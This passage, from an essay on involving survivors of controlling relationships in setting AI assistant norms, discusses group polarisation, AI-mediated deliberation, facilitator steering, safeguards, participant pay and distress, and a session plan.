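If a survivors' group moves from mildly to strongly favouring a blunt reply, that could be polarisation or insight. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, because both shift opinions and make them more alike. When Munir and colleagues had people reflect individually before labelling posts, the labels became more varied, so much of the convergence probably comes from being in a group.

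The members' reasons are more helpful. If a woman has changed her mind because another member's partner installed software that copied every message to him, she has learned a fact that bears on the norm, and she can tell it to people outside the group. If she can only say that everybody felt strongly, an organiser has less reason to trust the change. The group's composition matters too. The Colorado researchers grouped people by political leaning, so the groups heard few arguments from the other side. People who have had controlling partners will include conservatives and feminists, women who wanted to be told the truth and women who were glad nobody told them. An organiser who recruits only through one activist network will lose much of this variety. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' shared feminist commitments reduced friction.

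### AI systems as mediators

A company that wanted thousands of people to have discussions like these would soon run out of facilitators, so it might use a language model to facilitate them. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop methods of public input that had to work with at least 500 people. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the results in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. Several teams had a model moderate discussions, summarise what people said or ask follow-up questions.

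The best evidence for AI mediation is an experiment that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, with more than 5,000 participants in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote down an opinion on a political question. A model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, then revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators somewhat more often than not, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the members of a group can all accept a statement without understanding why their partners behaved as they did. If they all start out blaming themselves, even a good mediator of this kind will write a statement that blames them.

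Moats and Ganguly quote an exchange that shows a subtler problem. Asked how a chatbot should answer someone who is thinking about an abortion, a participant wrote that the person should get help from an organisation that won't push her either way, and information about the medical support available. The chatbot replied, "It sounds like you value supporting others" in decisions that reflect their own values. This summary is accurate, but it leaves out the medical support and turns the warning about organisations with agendas into a general remark about agendas. The exercise then turned such summaries into cards for other participants to vote on. A woman who said that he reads her messages at night might find that she had voted for "respecting privacy".

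Objecting to a bad summary takes some confidence, particularly when the summary is more fluent than what the person said. Some people may not want to talk to a model at all. One of the ten teams, working with disabled people in the United States and people in the Global South, found that satisfaction differed between participants who trusted AI and those who didn't. OpenAI also noted that people who were anxious about AI might be less willing to take part. So a discussion that a model moderates may lose some of the people who have the most objections to the model.

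Using a developer's own model also risks biasing the result, because the developer trained it to follow the norms under discussion. OpenAI admits a milder version of this problem. The model it used to compare people's rankings with its Model Spec had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the text.

### How a facilitator can lead people to the wanted answer

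Suppose the company would prefer the assistant to answer the woman's question without commenting on her partner, because this is simple and won't lead to lawsuits. It hires a facilitator who knows this and hopes for another contract. The facilitator opens the first meeting with a true story about a woman who felt insulted when a stranger commented on her marriage. When one participant says she wishes somebody had told her, the facilitator thanks her and moves on, but when another says she wanted to make up her own mind, the facilitator writes "respect" on the board. By the third meeting, the group agrees that respect means answering the question. The facilitator hasn't lied, and the participants sincerely believe they reached the view themselves.

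The wording of an opinion poll can mislead too, but the achievement thesis makes the problem worse in a discussion. Bright's complaint about academics also applies to facilitators, who can treat a participant who keeps disagreeing as someone who hasn't achieved the standpoint yet. A facilitator from an activist organisation could do this as easily as one paid by the company.

Steering can be unintentional, and it can be hard to distinguish from good facilitation. In one of the workshops that Gao and colleagues describe, a group was discussing a news report of a trial. One participant thought that it gave too much detail about the killing and that the list needed a label for this. Another hesitated because, although she disliked articles like that one, details such as the man following and threatening the victim had helped her recognise coercive control, a pattern of domination within a relationship.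 The facilitator then suggested that sensationalism is about the quality of information and excess is about its quantity, and concluded that the list needed both labels. The distinction is useful, but it came from the facilitator and settled the matter in favour of a new label. In the exchange, the second participant's point that some details reveal a pattern got no label of its own.

Much of the steering happens before anyone meets. OpenAI says that the requests it selected shaped the feedback it received. The STELA researchers chose toxic speech as the subject, so participants who cared more about bad medical advice had little chance to say so. Moats and Ganguly describe British public hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s that required certain kinds of evidence, which sidelined activists who wanted to argue that the plants were a bad use of money rather than unsafe. If the developer asks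 survivors only to choose between two wordings, they can't say that the assistant should offer a way to delete the conversation.

### Safeguards and what they can detect

The easiest safeguard is to have people record their judgments privately before the first meeting and after the last one. Comparing the two shows how many people changed their minds and in which direction, which can reveal polarisation. Comparing the final private judgments with a public vote can also reveal people who only went along with the group. If 20 of the 24 raise their hands for a reply and only 14 choose it in private, six of them were probably being polite or felt under pressure. A third private judgment a month later would show whether the change lasted. None of these comparisons can show whether people learned something or were steered, because a person who has been skilfully led will also give the new answer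 in private and go on believing it.

Running parallel groups under different facilitators can reveal one facilitator's influence. Suppose two facilitators each lead twelve people, and afterwards 11 of the first twelve want the assistant to mention the partner's control, but only 7 of the second twelve do. If the facilitators made no difference and the participants judged independently, a gap at least that large would still occur about 15% of the time. A gap of 12 to 6 or larger would occur only about once in 70 times. Since members of a group influence one another, real gaps will be larger than these calculations allow for, even without steering. With so few people, the comparison can therefore catch only very heavy steering. Comparing participants' reasons is more informative. If one facilitator's groups all talk about "respect" and nobody in the other groups uses the word, someone should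 check the transcripts for steering.

Comparing parallel groups won't reveal steering that both facilitators share. If the company trained them together and gave them the same script, their groups may agree for that reason. An organiser could reduce the risk by choosing facilitators with different views, such as a refuge worker and a marriage counsellor, and letting each write her own questions.

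Participants should also be free to reject a concept that a facilitator offers. Telling them so at the start isn't enough, because people tend to agree with someone who is being kind to them. The test of students' knowledge of past racism included invented events as well as real ones, to identify students who believed everything. A facilitator could do something similar by offering two or three concepts, such as coercive control and "poor communication between partners", after telling the group that at least one may be wrong. She would then ask where each fails to fit what happened to them. If the group accepts them all, its acceptance of coercive control is little evidence that the concept fits. If it rejects one and can say why, she has some evidence that it is testing what she says. She has to offer each concept in good faith, though, and be prepared for the group to choose the one she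 didn't expect.

Publishing dissent lets outsiders see which arguments the group heard and rejected. Dissenters should write their own statements, because a facilitator's summary can weaken an argument without anyone noticing, as the chatbot's summary of the abortion answer did. The report should also say how many people left before the end. In the feminicide project, 113 people registered, 50 came to the first workshop, and 28 took part in the last stage. Gao and colleagues think people should be free to choose how much they do, which seems right for such painful material. But if the people who disagree are the ones who leave, the final group will look more united than the first.

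Independent convening means that somebody other than the developer recruits participants, hires facilitators and owns the record. This removes a motive for steering participants, though it does less to detect steering, and it allows someone to publish a result that the company dislikes. Moats and Ganguly also argue that participation in AI shouldn't happen through AI companies alone. But the convener will have interests too, and a charity that depends on one donor, or that has campaigned for years for blunt warnings, may steer participants as effectively as a company would. The convener should therefore state its position in advance and accept the same checks.

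The developer can still ignore the result. Peter and Devlin classify all the exercises they review, including STELA and Collective Constitutional AI, as consultation, because participants give their views but have no power over the final model. They cite other researchers' warnings about "participation-washing", in which a company publicizes the people it consulted but gives them no real influence. A developer could commit beforehand to answering each recommendation publicly, with reasons, so that anyone can count how many it adopted.

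### Pay, time and distress

Participants in STELA received $75 an hour, or $150 for a survey and a discussion. Gao and colleagues did not pay participants in their first workshop. They later paid $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop, or $100 to participants who also facilitated. For the labelling, they paid everyone $40, plus $50 to $150 for people who labelled at least five articles. They worried that paying by the article would reward speed, and that paying nothing would attract only people who could afford to volunteer. Paying people in many countries was also slow, and some researchers advanced the money themselves.

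Payment needs more care when a participant's partner watches her bank account. An unexplained $75 from a research company could start the kind of quarrel the norm was supposed to prevent. An organiser should ask each person how she wants to be paid and be ready to hold the money for her until later. Payment also shouldn't depend on attending every session or completing any particular one, because someone who needs the money may then feel she has to stay in a discussion that is making her ill.

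Childcare, evening sessions and the option of joining by phone would make it a little easier for people with less time to attend several weeks of meetings. The organiser should also hold private interviews, so that someone who can manage only an hour can still say what happened to her.

Distress is harder to plan for. In STELA, participants saw content warnings, could skip any question about a chatbot conversation, and identified themselves to each other by two letters. Gao and colleagues kept the discussion rooms small, encouraged breaks, and ended the first workshop by honouring the victims and doing a breathing exercise. They found that anger at the articles brought some groups together, and that several participants came to the weekly calls partly for company. Those are signs of a well-run project, but most of these people had chosen to work on the subject, and they were reading about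 strangers. Someone who describes her own marriage may feel much worse afterwards, when she is home alone. A trained support worker, whose job is to help the participants and not the research, should be available during each meeting and for some time after.

### A session plan for the controlling-partner case

The developer could pay a university or a domestic abuse charity to run the process, under a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds. The organisation would recruit twenty-four people who left a controlling partner at least a year ago and divide them into four groups of six, with a group for men if enough men want one. It would find about half of them through support organisations and the rest through doctors, libraries and advertisements that ask about phones and money and don't use the word "control". Two facilitators with different backgrounds would each lead two groups.

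1. **Private interview, one hour.** A trained interviewer asks what the partner read, when he read it and what he did next. The participant then reads the woman's question and three possible replies, chooses one in private and writes down why.
2. **First meeting.** The group goes round the room with one question, such as what each person used to say to explain a bad evening. The facilitator offers no concepts and writes up what people say in their own words.
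3. **Second meeting.** Members look for what their accounts have in common and for cases that don't fit. The facilitator then offers two or three concepts and asks where each goes wrong.
4. **Third meeting.** A member of the developer's staff shows how the assistant answers at present and how often a stricter rule would raise the subject of control with couples who have no such problem. The staff member answers questions and then leaves. The group drafts a norm, and may decide instead that the question is the wrong one.
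5. **Fourth meeting.** Each group receives the draft and the reasons of a group that had the other facilitator, and writes down its objections.
6. **Fifth meeting.** The groups answer the objections and revise their drafts. Everyone then chooses among the three original replies in private again, and anyone who disagrees with her group can write a dissent. The organiser asks for the same private choice a month later.

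Each person gives twelve hours, with five two-hour meetings, an hour for the interview and an hour for reading and private choices. At $75 an hour, paying all twenty-four people would cost $21,600, less than a quarter of what OpenAI gave each team in 2023. Facilitators, support workers and recruitment would cost more than that. The total would still be small for a company that serves millions of people, although no company could afford this process for every norm. The process makes most sense where a mistake could hurt someone badly and the people affected have probably learned to excuse what happens to them.

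The groups may disagree. Suppose three want the assistant to ask an ordinary question about how the couple make decisions, and one wants it to say nothing until the woman mentions being afraid. That group's members might explain that her partner could ask why the assistant was so curious about him, and that they would have had no good answer. The convener should publish both drafts with their reasons, and the private choices from before and after. The developer would then have to say which draft it will adopt, and what it would tell a woman whose partner asks her about the assistant's curiosity.
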